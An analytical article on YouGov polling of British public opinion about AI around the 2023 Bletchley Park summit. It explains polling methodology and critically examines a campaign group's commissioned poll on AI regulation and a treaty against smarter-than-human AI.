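# YouGov polling in Britain around the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

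## The Bletchley Park summit and how a YouGov poll is made

In October 2023, in the fortnight before the UK government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the polling company YouGov carried out two surveys of British opinion on artificial intelligence. Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on the technology, commissioned the first. According to Control AI's *Poll Results*, YouGov interviewed 2,086 UK adults on 18 and 19 October. The survey's best-known finding, which the group announced in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), is that 60% backed an international treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI. YouGov ran the second survey on its own account on 26 October, with 2,805 adults in Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland. The best-known finding from that survey, reported in YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial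 intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, is that 18% said the risk to humanity's survival was their first thought when AI came up.

The two numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. How far either can be trusted depends partly on what governments were discussing that autumn and partly on how YouGov arrives at a percentage.

### The summit

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate in Milton Keynes where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives its purpose as considering the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and how countries might reduce them together. Frontier AI was the organisers' term for the most capable general-purpose models of the time, so the agenda was narrower than "AI" in the ordinary sense. Delegates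 discussed disinformation and inequality, but they focused mainly on what the most powerful systems might do next.

Accounts of the summit give the number of countries as 27 or 28. The UK government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 guest governments, including China and the United States, and the host brings the total to 28. The summit's declaration also lists 28 countries, plus the European Union, but they are not quite the same 28. Chile is in the declaration but not on the attendee list, while New Zealand, which is on the attendee list, joined the declaration only in October 2024. The attendee list also includes some 40 companies and industry bodies, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to Tencent, and more than 40 universities, think tanks and civil society groups, but not Control AI.

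Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set out the government's position at the Royal Society on 26 October, the same day that YouGov ran its own survey. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of a "super intelligence". He added that people did not need to lose sleep over that "right now". He said "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", because the government had a presumption in favour of innovation and could not write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. Instead, the state would learn to test the models itself, through a taskforce that already had £100 million and a new AI Safety Institute that would evaluate new types of AI.

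This argument has a gap. Sunak also said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies building it, and that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework". That is a good reason for government testing and an equally good reason to make the tests compulsory, which Sunak stopped short of doing.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether anyone intended it or not, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries. The participating countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to match, while accepting that approaches might differ from country to country. They banned nothing and created no international regulator.

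Ministers reported the other results a week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Countries and leading companies had agreed a plan to test frontier models before and after release, and the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. The AI Safety Institute had opened. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would chair an international report on the state of the science, and South Korea and France would host the next meetings. No statute required the testing plan, so it depended on the companies' consent. The two proposals for which the Control AI poll is remembered, a global watchdog and a treaty against smarter-than-human AI, therefore went well beyond anything the governments at Bletchley adopted.

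### The panel and the weights

YouGov has polled Britain over the internet since 2000. It draws its samples from an online panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys and who earn points they can exchange for small sums of money. The British version of YouGov's *Methodology* puts the panel at more than a million adults. The Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker Technical Report*, which describes a survey drawn from the same panel, gives a figure of over 400,000 active members in the UK. The larger figure probably includes people who registered but no longer answer surveys.

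Anyone can join the panel, but members cannot choose their surveys. YouGov selects a group that resembles the adult population in age, gender, social class and education, invites that group, and lets each person answer once. This keeps out people who would turn up only because the subject excites them, which on a subject like AI is worth a good deal. (YouGov does let any visitor to its website answer its daily questions, but it leaves those answers out of the final figures.)

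The people who respond never match the population exactly, so YouGov weights the results by counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. In a voting survey of 2,122 people, whose tables YouGov (2023) published for *The Times* that August, only 184 respondents, or 8.7%, rated their attention to politics as low, at 0 to 2 on a ten-point scale. YouGov's target for that group was 19%, so it counted the 184 as 403, or about 2.2 people each. The correction was larger for men under 25 without a higher education, where YouGov counted 28 respondents as 91.

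Weighting of this kind corrects the balance between groups, but not differences within a group. If politically inattentive people who join a survey panel think differently from those who don't, giving the joiners more weight increases the error. An LSE blog post about Brexit polling suggested a related problem as a working hypothesis. People who stay active on YouGov for years may be more politically engaged than the general public, in a way that conventional weighting does not remove. Polls about AI could have a similar problem, since people who spend time answering questions online may well be more comfortable with the technology than people who don't. The published weights don't show how large that effect is.

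### Whose questions, and who sees the tables

YouGov's editorial staff write and publish their own surveys, with the stated aim of asking neutral questions about current issues. Commissioned surveys use the same panel, but an outside client pays for them, usually helps choose the questions, and decides whether and how to publish the answers. The international version of YouGov's *Methodology* acknowledges this discretion over publication. Commissioned polls use real respondents and the same weighting as other surveys, so the client's involvement doesn't make them false. The client influences which proposals reach the questionnaire, how they are worded, and which results go at the top of the press release.

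Disclosure is the main safeguard. A UK Parliament committee has noted that British law does not formally regulate political polling, apart from a ban on publishing results while people are voting. The industry instead has its own body, the British Polling Council, to which YouGov belongs. The council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires any report of a poll to name the client, the dates, the method, the sample size and the population it represents. Within two working days of publication, the pollster must also post full tables or supply them on request. The tables must include the exact questions, in the order respondents saw them, and the figures before and after weighting.

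Private clients may keep a poll to themselves, but once they publish part of it, the pollster must disclose the details of that part and any other findings that bear on the same topic or cast doubt on the published results. A campaign group therefore cannot properly publish a favourable answer and withhold a related unfavourable one, though it can avoid asking a question that might produce an unfavourable answer. The British Polling Council has described itself as neither an arbiter nor a guarantee of quality, so a poll may satisfy every rule and still rely on a leading question.

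### The margin of error

Two samples of the same population will differ a little by luck. The margin of error is the range that such luck would explain, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of people giving an answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of people who answered. Take a result of 50% among YouGov's 2,805 respondents. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25, dividing by 2,805 and taking the root gives 0.0094, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0185, or about 1.9 percentage points in either direction. The same result in a subgroup of 300 carries about 5.7 points.

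| People answering | Result | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,805 (YouGov's own survey) | 50% | ±1.9 |
| 2,805 (YouGov's own survey) | 18% | ±1.4 |
| 2,086 (Control AI poll) | 60% | ±2.1 |
| 300 (a subgroup) | 50% | ±5.7 |
| 100 (a small subgroup) | 50% | ±9.8 |

Comparisons between subgroups are less certain than either figure alone, because both figures have sampling error. With 300 people in each of two groups and results near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so a six-point gap between the voters of two parties may be due to chance. YouGov warns readers in its tables not to use percentages from fewer than 100 respondents.

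The margin of error formula assumes a random sample in which every adult was equally likely to be picked. YouGov's polls don't meet that assumption, because people choose to join its panel and YouGov selects only from those who did. The formula is still a useful guide to how much results would vary if YouGov repeated the poll with the same panel, but it doesn't account for systematic differences between the panel and the public.

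Weighting also widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count more than others is less precise than an unweighted sample of the same size. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For the August voting survey, using only the weights for political attention, this reduces 2,122 respondents to an effective 1,870 or so and raises the margin from 2.1 points to 2.3. The full set of weights would widen the margin further. YouGov's *AI and Jobs* (2023), an American survey from the same summer, reported ±2.7 points for 2,000 people, where the simple formula gives 2.2. If weighting widened the margin of the British survey of 26 October by the same proportion, it would rise from 1.9 points to about 2.3.

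Elections are a harsher test of polling accuracy. The British Polling Council requires its members to state with voting polls that, on the record of recent general elections, there is a nine in ten chance that a party's true support lies within 4 points of the estimate. The rule came out of the council's response to an official inquiry into the 2015 polls. For a random sample of 2,000, the formula gives a margin of less than 2 points at that level of confidence. Real errors have thus been about twice what the theory allows, on a question that pollsters have practised for decades and can check against the count. They will have no such check for a poll about an AI treaty. It is reasonable to treat differences of four points or less in these surveys as noise.

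### What the wording does

Sampling error is the part of the problem that comes with a formula. The wording of a question can move a result much further.

The best-documented effect is acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever a question proposes. Survey researchers have explained it in several ways. Some people are agreeable. Others assume the statement is the researcher's view and defer to it. Others are saving effort. When people are asked to consider a claim, they look first for reasons why it might be true, and a respondent in a hurry stops there. YouGov screens out people who answer too fast or give the same reply repeatedly, which should catch the worst cases of hurrying but not people who agree out of politeness.

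Acquiescence can distort findings that whole literatures rely on. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reviews 60 published articles, 28 of which had fielded questions about a false or conspiratorial claim. The inflation arises because studies so often offer a statement and ask whether the respondent agrees. Support for a policy may behave differently from beliefs about facts, so it would be rash to assume an effect of the same size in polling on AI rules. The direction is the same, though. A list of proposed rules, each with an invitation to support it, will tend to get more support than the same ideas would if each were paired with an alternative. Asking "do you support or oppose" helps somewhat. A better check is to give half the sample the opposite proposal and see whether the two halves give consistent answers.

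The answer options also affect a poll's results. A "don't know" button lets people without a view say so, and the headline figure then depends on how the pollster treats them. In YouGov's August tables, Labour had 29% of all respondents, but 45% once YouGov removed those who did not know, would not vote or refused to say, and adjusted for likelihood to vote. Both figures are correct. A neutral option such as "neither optimistic nor pessimistic" also takes in people without a view, but it combines those who have never thought about the matter with those who have weighed it and feel torn.

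Such effects are strongest when people's opinions are weak. Someone who has voted Labour for thirty years will say so however the question is worded, but someone with no settled view has to form an answer on the spot and will draw on the question itself. A large part of the public was in that position on AI in 2023. About half of the respondents in YouGov's own survey said they had little or no understanding of it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion surveys, likewise reports that familiarity is growing but uneven, and that the evidence on whether people feel positive or negative is mixed.

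If a pollster asked one group whether they support "a global watchdog to regulate AI", and another whether they support "an international body with the power to overrule British law on AI", the two groups would almost certainly answer differently, even though both questions could describe the same institution. "Watchdog" suggests protection without mentioning any loss of sovereignty, while the second wording emphasises sovereignty without mentioning the dangers of AI. Each result would still be a true report of how people answered the question they were asked.

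## YouGov's own survey of October 2023: first thoughts, optimism and confidence

YouGov's summit-week article covered what people think of first when AI comes up, how well they believe they understand it, what they expect from it, and whether they trust tech companies and governments to handle it.

### Jobs first, survival second

Half of Britons told YouGov that AI first made them think of its impact on everyday life, such as jobs and society. Another 18% thought first of the risk to humanity's survival. The remaining third or so presumably had something else in mind or did not know.

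YouGov presented the result as a corrective to the news. Despite the "apocalyptic focus" of the front pages, it wrote, "only 18%" thought of survival first. It also pointed to the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions, which had just warned Sunak not to lose sight of the "here and now" threat to jobs. The contrast with the front pages is fair, in that people were still thinking mostly about ordinary life. But the survey recorded only one first thought per person, which is weak evidence for the judgement implied by "only". A call-centre worker who thinks first of redundancy may also believe that AI could kill everyone, and someone who thinks first of killer robots may just be remembering a film.

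The 18% figure is therefore of some use to a minister deciding how to open a speech on AI, but it is very little evidence of whether voters want the government to work on extreme risks.

### What people thought they knew, and what they expected

Only 7% of people said they had a "great deal" of understanding of what AI is, and 6% said the same of the issues around it. Across the two questions, 37–40% claimed a fair amount of understanding and 49–54% said they had little or none. Among people aged 18 to 24, 55–63% claimed a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 34–36% of those over 65.

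These are self-ratings, so they measure confidence as well as knowledge. A student who uses ChatGPT every day could easily rate themselves above a retired engineer who has read about neural networks, even if the engineer knows more.

On the impact AI would have, 16% of the public were optimistic, 35% pessimistic and 35% neither. The 86% who gave one of these answers included many who had said they knew little or nothing about AI.

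### Confidence in companies and governments

On most weekdays, according to YouGov's *Daily results*, the company asks a large sample of its panel at least one set of three or four topical questions. The best-documented result comes from 26 October, when YouGov (2023) asked 2,805 adults in Great Britain how much confidence they had, if any, that "current and future UK governments" could "effectively regulate the development and use of AI". The answers were 2%, 11%, 43%, 30% and 14%, which fit YouGov's usual scale of a great deal of confidence, a fair amount, not very much, none at all and "don't know". On that reading, 73% had little or no confidence.

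The first two figures add up to 13%, yet the summit-week article puts the share with confidence at 14%. Rounding can explain this. If the exact shares were 2.4% and 11.4%, YouGov would print them as 2% and 11%, but their sum is 13.8%, which rounds to 14%. (The 14% at the other end of the scale is a different group of people, and the match is a coincidence.)

It's also possible that the two figures come from different samples. YouGov (2023) published two other questions on 26 October, one on how much the government had achieved in the last year and one on office romances. With the AI question they make up a complete daily set, which leaves no obvious room for the questions about first thoughts, understanding and optimism. The article's text gives no date or sample size, so the 26 October date and the 2,805 respondents are certain only for the confidence question. The other results may have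 come from a separate survey at about the same time, and any margin of error for them assumes a sample of similar size. A one-point difference hardly matters in itself, but the possible second sample matters when comparing October with the spring.

YouGov did the fieldwork on the day Sunak told the Royal Society that the UK would not rush to regulate. Some people will have answered before they heard about the speech and others never heard about it, so the result is not a reliable verdict on it. The question also covered future governments, so it was about the British state as much as the prime minister. The party breakdown suggests that people took it that way. YouGov found that 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters were confident, a gap small enough to be noise. If respondents had mainly been judging Sunak, his own party's voters would surely have been much more confident.

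Tech companies did little better, with just 18% of respondents thinking that the firms developing AI would do so responsibly. YouGov noted that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for governments to create regulators, but the public also doubted the institutions they wanted to handle the problem.

Optimists were the exception, but only on companies, with 50% confident in the firms and 45% not. If this group was the whole 16%, it contained about 450 of the 2,805 people sampled. A five-point lead in a group that size is well inside the margin of error, so YouGov was right to call them "divided". Half of 16% is 8% of the public, so optimists made up close to half of everyone who trusted the companies. Among the other 84% of the public, confidence was roughly 12%. Even among optimists, 58% lacked confidence in governments' ability to regulate.

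YouGov suggested that low expectations of companies and regulators might explain why so few people were optimistic. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who already thinks AI will end badly has reason to doubt whoever is in charge of it. A general distrust of institutions would produce the same pattern without either belief causing the other. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

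YouGov's article reports no question on whether people had heard of the summit or what they expected from it. Neither of the other questions YouGov published on 26 October concerns the summit. Another pollster, Savanta, did ask about it, as PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* describes.

### Had anything changed since May?

YouGov had asked the same questions in May, and it wrote in October that attitudes had stayed constant on all of them. The figures for first thoughts support this. In a June article, YouGov (2023) put the spring figures at 17% for AI's apocalyptic potential and 52% for everyday implications. The October figures were 18% and 50%, and the differences are well within sampling error.

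Confidence in government is a harder case. In the spring 68% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and the daily question of 26 October gives 73%. The margin of error for a difference between two samples is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If the spring sample had 2,000 people, the first term is 0.68 × 0.32 / 2,000, the second is 0.73 × 0.27 / 2,805, and the margin is 2.6 points, or about 3.2 after allowing for weighting. Chance alone could explain a five-point gap only if the spring sample had fewer than about 600 people, which is unlikely for a national YouGov poll.

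So sampling error probably doesn't account for the whole gap, but there are other possible explanations. All the published figures are rounded, and the unrounded difference could be as small as 3.5 points. The daily respondents may also have just answered the question about what the government had achieved in the last year, which could have led some of them to rate it lower. And if the October article did draw on a separate survey, that survey's figure could have been nearer to 68%, in which case YouGov's "constant" and the daily question's 73% would both be correct.

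A small fall in confidence between May and October is more likely than not. The share of people who were either confident or unsure fell from 32% in the spring to 27% in October, but the June article doesn't separate the two groups, so the extra sceptics could have been people who lost faith in the government or people who previously had no view. Confidence was already very low in May and had not risen by October, after a summer of official activity on AI.

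### AI as a cause of extinction

The same June article contains a second 17% figure, which is easily confused with the first. Since 2016 YouGov has occasionally asked Britons which causes are most likely to bring about human extinction, letting them choose up to three from a list. "Robots/artificial intelligence" was chosen by 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. The ten-point rise between the last two surveys is too large to be explained by sampling error. AI was also the only item on the list to rise over those 15 months, during which ChatGPT was released and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to have the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

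AI had moved up the list of possible causes of extinction, but was still a long way behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). The share of people who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten.

The two results of 17% in the same article came from different questions, and the people behind them need not overlap much. The first-thought question was about what comes to mind when people think of AI, while the tracker was about what might cause human extinction. Someone who thinks about AI only in connection with their job can still tick "robots" in the tracker. Neither question measures how likely people think the danger is or how much it worries them. Someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely can still name three possible causes.

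A list of options also suggests answers to respondents, so Rethink Priorities, a research organisation and think tank, repeated the exercise without one. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a survey of 1,452 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024. Each respondent wrote down the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model categorised the answers, and the researchers checked its work by hand and weighted the results to match the adult population. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came top with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%).

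Putting AI on a list appears to nearly double its share, and the real effect may be larger. Most people gave three answers to the Rethink Priorities survey's open question, while Elsey and Moss calculate from YouGov's totals that its respondents typically chose about two from the list. More answers per person should raise every percentage, but in the Rethink Priorities survey only climate change's was higher, while AI's was lower. AI made up roughly 3% of all answers to the open question and more than 8% of those chosen from the list. The comparison is rough because the surveys were a year apart, drew on different panels and set different time limits, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

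Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry about looking silly, and feel able to choose it only when it appears on a pollster's list. The second explanation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it would mean that open questions understate the concern as well as removing the effect of prompting.

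A weakness of both formats is that respondents can choose at most three answers, so AI's score depends on how they see the other options. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to name AI more often than other voters did. Elsey and Moss suspect this is partly because these voters were much less likely to name climate change, which freed up one of their three choices. Similarly, if a war makes people more afraid of nuclear weapons, AI may fall in YouGov's tracker even though nobody has become less worried about it.

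The June 2023 article also reports a very different result from a question with no cap. In it, 64% said the government should be developing realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% a year earlier and 27% in 2016. That put AI level with volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, but well below nuclear threats (88%) and pandemics (87%). It is easy to want a plan, though, and 62% wanted one for meteorites.

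### YouGov's readings since 2023

YouGov has continued to ask about AI, but none of the British surveys below repeats the October 2023 questions, so they don't extend the series. They do show how much the results depend on the question asked.

In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults general questions about AI. It found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, with 29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned (the figures are rounded). Another 20% were not very concerned or not concerned at all. Comparing the 75% with the 18% of October 2023 doesn't show that fear of AI has quadrupled, because the earlier question asked for one first thought, while the later one raised the threat itself. It is also easy to say you are "somewhat concerned" about something that "could eventually" happen, so the 29% is probably the better guide to how many people feel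 strongly.

| What the pollster counted | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People whose first thought about AI is the risk to human survival | YouGov, October 2023 | 18% |
| People who pick AI from a list as one of up to three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, 2023 | 17% |
| People who write in AI as one of three likeliest causes | Elsey and Moss, summer 2024 | 9% |
| People who want government contingency plans for threats from robots and AI | YouGov, 2023 | 64% |
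| People concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | YouGov, December 2025 | 75% |

YouGov's own researchers have concluded too much from one of these measures. In a paper on opinion in 12 countries, English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) report that "robots / artificial intelligence" averaged 13% on the extinction list across nine countries in the summer of 2025, one point behind the bees dying out. They conclude that the public seems unlikely to regard AI as an existential threat. But the list shows only that people rank other dangers higher. They may still worry a great deal about AI, and a few months later three-quarters of UK adults told YouGov that they were concerned.

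The closest later equivalent to the first-thought question is an experiment from April 2026. YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,263 UK adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, with follow-up questions that depended on their replies. Productivity came up in 53% of the interviews, employment in 31% and safety or catastrophic risk in 26%. The gap between jobs and catastrophe was much smaller than in 2023, when the figures were 50% and 18%. But these people had chosen to chat with an AI, YouGov says they don't represent the nation, and each could raise as many subjects as they liked. The safety category also included weapons and military use. The result is at most a hint that mentioning catastrophic risk has become more ordinary.

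The rise in how well Britons say they understand AI is easier to believe. In the paper by English and colleagues, 65% rate their knowledge of AI as great or good, whereas fewer than half claimed a great or fair understanding in 2023. The wording isn't identical, but the difference is about 20 points and many more people now use the technology. Britons have not grown fonder of AI as they have become more familiar with it. Britain and the United States were the most sceptical of the countries surveyed. Among Britons, 31% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, while 28% thought the opposite, and just 6% believed that AI had been good for British democracy.

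The same paper has the clearest British result on regulation. Asked to choose, 78% preferred that governments put "effective regulations" in place even if this slowed AI down, and 8% preferred free development even if that meant less regulation. On 19 February 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 4,668 adults in Great Britain which view of AI's development came closest to their own, and the answers split 79% to 8%, with 13% for the remaining option. The figures are so close that the question very probably offered the same choice.

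The word "effective" explains most of the gap between this 78% and the 14% who trusted governments to regulate AI in 2023. That year YouGov asked whether governments could regulate AI effectively, and most people doubted it. The later question was whether effective regulation, assuming it was achieved, would be worth the delay. A person can consistently say yes to that while doubting that governments could achieve it. The 78% is therefore support for rules that work, and nobody knows how many of those people would support the rules a government actually wrote.

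One specific proposal, a tax on work done by AI, was less popular. When YouGov asked about it in 2026, 47% were in favour and 20% against, and voters of different parties no longer agreed. Support was 55–58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, but 38% among Conservatives, while Reform UK voters were almost evenly split, 34% to 31%.

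## The YouGov poll commissioned by Control AI: regulation, a global watchdog and a treaty

In its own surveys, YouGov mostly asked Britons about AI and its regulators in general terms. In a poll for Control AI on 18 and 19 October 2023, it asked them about roughly a dozen specific proposals, and a majority supported every proposal the group reported on.

### A campaign against voluntary rules

Control AI was weeks old at the time. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group's founding to October 2023, in the run-up to the summit. The group's main target was the "responsible scaling policy", a voluntary plan under which an AI company tests its models for dangerous abilities as they become more powerful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published one, and a version of the idea was on the summit's agenda. Control AI argued that such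 policies would let companies keep building more powerful models without any real limit.

Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, also worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, was invited to the summit. In *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears*, Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported Leahy's warning that governments were about to agree a style of regulation that would leave the development of "god-like" AI almost unchecked. *The Guardian* published the article two days after YouGov finished its interviews.

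The group's own programme went much further than anything on the summit's agenda. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a worldwide cap of 10²⁴ calculations on the computing power used to train any one AI system, which they put at around the size of ChatGPT. Only one international laboratory, called MAGIC, could exceed the cap. Companies building the larger systems below it would have to show regulators that their systems were safe before going ahead. Governments would also maintain a "kill switch" to halt development in an emergency.

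Miotti and Wasil wrote that these proposals had "strong support among the British and American public", citing five percentages from "recent YouGov polling". Three came from American respondents, in polls for the AI Policy Institute, a US group, though only the paper's appendix shows which country each figure comes from. The two British figures were 78% for a "global watchdog" and 74% for preventing superhuman AI. Neither measured support for a computing cap or MAGIC. A watchdog inspects other people's work, whereas MAGIC would police everyone else and also do the most advanced AI research itself, in a closed facility. Someone who wants a treaty against smarter-than-human AI could reasonably object to MAGIC, because its scientists could build such AI once they and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe.

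### The results

Control AI published the poll on 25 October, a week before the summit and the day before Sunak's speech, and directed readers to coverage in the *i* newspaper. These are the results in Control AI's release. A dash means the group gave no figure for opposition.

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| **International** | | |
| A global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% |
| A treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% | – |
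| **Domestic** | | |
| A ban on non-consensual deepfakes | 86% | 5% |
| Liability for tech companies whose technology causes harm | 79% | – |
| Compulsory registration of large training runs | 74% | 8% |
| Treating AI as a powerful and dangerous technology | 72% | – |
| Rules on creating models, as opposed to deploying them | 71% | 9% |
| Government power to prohibit the release of a model | 70% | – |
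| Government power to regulate the most advanced current models | 69% | – |
| Limits on models that nobody yet understands | 69% | 11% |
| **Pace** | | |
| Preventing AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | – |
| Slowing the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |

For the treaty, the group published only the level of support. Forty per cent of respondents did not support it, but the release doesn't show how many opposed it and how many had no view. An American poll offers a rough guide. *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a list kept by PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, reports that Americans supported such a treaty by 49% to 20% in an AI Policy Institute poll. If British opposition was about the same, supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one.

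Control AI stressed that opinion did not divide along party lines, and its figures mostly support this. More than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters wanted to prevent a rapid rise to superhuman AI. Between 78% and 83% of each party's voters had little or no trust in technology chief executives, and those figures are too close to rank the parties. Labour and Conservative voters differed more clearly on whether AI was an important issue for public policy, with 73% of Labour voters and 63% of Conservatives saying it was. With around 500 people in each group, chance could explain a gap of about 6 points, so the 10-point gap probably means that Labour voters did care more.

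Among people who voted Remain in the 2016 EU referendum, 85% supported a global watchdog, compared with 81% of Leave voters. The order reversed on the treaty, which 60% of Remain voters and 69% of Leave voters supported. If each group had about 750 people, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the nine-point gap is too big to be noise. Control AI concluded that attitudes to bodies such as the EU don't predict attitudes to international AI regulation. That may be so, but the two proposals also differ. A watchdog is an institution with power over Britain, while a treaty of this kind mainly stops people from building something. Leave voters are older on average, and may just have been keener to stop the technology.

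Support for the watchdog was above the national figure of 78% among both Remain and Leave voters, so it must have been well below that among people who did not vote in 2016. If these non-voters made up a quarter of the sample, and Remain and Leave voters split the rest evenly, about 63% of them supported the watchdog and just under half supported the treaty. Many non-voters will have been too young to vote in 2016, and others take little interest in politics, so the national totals depend more than usual on YouGov's weighting.

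### What respondents were agreeing to

Control AI's release doesn't include the full questions, the answer options or the order in which YouGov asked the questions. The order could matter a good deal, because one question, as quoted by Miotti and Wasil, was whether AI should be treated as an "incredibly powerful and dangerous technology". Respondents who had just read those words would probably look more favourably on a treaty, and the release doesn't show whether the treaty question came afterwards.

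Some of the British poll's wording can be inferred from the American poll. PauseAI quotes the American treaty question as "an international treaty to ban any 'smarter-than-human' artificial intelligence (AI)", and the British version very likely used the same phrase. Another American item was "Preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities", which 70% supported and 14% opposed. Control AI described the 74% result in its own poll in almost the same terms, as support for preventing AI from "rapidly" acquiring superhuman abilities.

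Accounts of the poll soon dropped that adverb. Miotti and Wasil reported that 74% wanted the government to prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group that was putting up billboards in London before the summit, told supporters in a newsletter that 74% believed preventing AI from exceeding human capabilities was "crucial". A person who wants superhuman AI to arrive slowly would agree with the original item but reject both paraphrases. The poll suggests that many people held this view, since 74% wanted to prevent a rapid rise but only 60% wanted a ban. At least 14% of the sample must therefore have backed the first but not the second.

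The release also describes the 60% both as support for an international treaty and as the share who believe that public policy should "outright prevent" AI from acquiring superhuman capabilities. These may be two questions with the same result, or one question that Control AI described in two ways. If it was one question, the second description leaves out the international part, which may have been the only reason some respondents supported the proposal.

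Control AI noted that voters supported every regulation the poll proposed. Real demand for rules would produce that result, but so would acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Respondents did distinguish between the proposals. Support ranged from 86% for a deepfake ban to 57% for slowing AI's progress, and nearly a quarter opposed a slowdown, five times as many as opposed the deepfake ban. Acquiescence could still have raised support for every proposal by several points, which would hardly matter to a result of 78% to 8% but could matter a lot to one of 57% or 60%.

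Answers to the technical questions are the hardest to take at face value. A training run is the long computation in which a company creates an AI model, and few people outside the industry had reason to know the term in 2023. Yet only 18% of respondents said they did not know whether companies should have to register large training runs, and only 20% said the same about regulating the creation of models. Control AI treated this as a sign of conviction, since people had chosen to support the rules "in spite of the technical nature of these questions". But about half of the public told YouGov that same month that they had little or no understanding of AI. If the two samples were alike, at least three in ten respondents gave an opinion on training runs while understanding little about AI.

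People can think that AI companies should tell the authorities what they are doing without knowing what a training run is, so "pseudo-opinions", the survey researchers' term for answers of this kind, is a little unfair here. The 74% is decent evidence of that general attitude, but it only weakly suggests that the public has considered a registration scheme and would still support it after hearing its drawbacks.

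Control AI also made two plain mistakes in the release. It dated the EU referendum to 2017 instead of 2016. It also wrote that "only 12%" had "much or little trust" in technology chief executives to act in the public interest on AI, which would cover nearly everyone except people with no trust at all. Since the group then reported that about 80% of each main party's voters had "little to no trust", the 12% must be the people with a good deal or a fair amount. On that reading, the result is reasonably consistent with YouGov's own survey, in which 18% were confident that tech companies would develop AI responsibly. The mistakes don't affect the data, but they suggest that nobody very carefully checked the release, which was the version of the poll that most people would have read.

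Control AI also overstated its political conclusion, that neither major party "risks alienating a meaningful portion of its electorate" by adopting AI safety policies. That seems right for a watchdog or a deepfake ban, but not for a slowdown, which 24% of the public opposed.

### YouGov's own questions about smarter-than-human AI

A month after the summit, from 1 to 4 December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 adults in Great Britain about similar kinds of AI, using a questionnaire it had designed itself. The survey therefore helps to check whether the unease in Control AI's poll came from the client's choice of questions.

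It did not, or at least not all of it. YouGov asked how comfortable people were with AI at three levels of intelligence.

| Intelligence of the AI | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent than the average person | 47% | 38% |
| Human-level | 37% | 50% |
| More intelligent than the average human | 26% | 60% |

Acquiescence can't easily explain this pattern, because a person inclined to agree with the questioner has no reason to become less comfortable from one row to the next. People were reacting both to how intelligent the AI was and to AI in general, since 38% were uncomfortable even with the least intelligent kind, in which YouGov included ChatGPT. Discomfort was 22 points higher for AI smarter than the average human.

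It is a coincidence that 60% were uncomfortable and 60% supported the treaty. People can be uncomfortable with something without wanting to outlaw it, and presumably few of the 38% who disliked the idea of tools like ChatGPT wanted the government to ban them. The thresholds also differ, because an AI can be more intelligent than the average human and still be far less capable than the "smarter-than-human" systems that Control AI had in mind.

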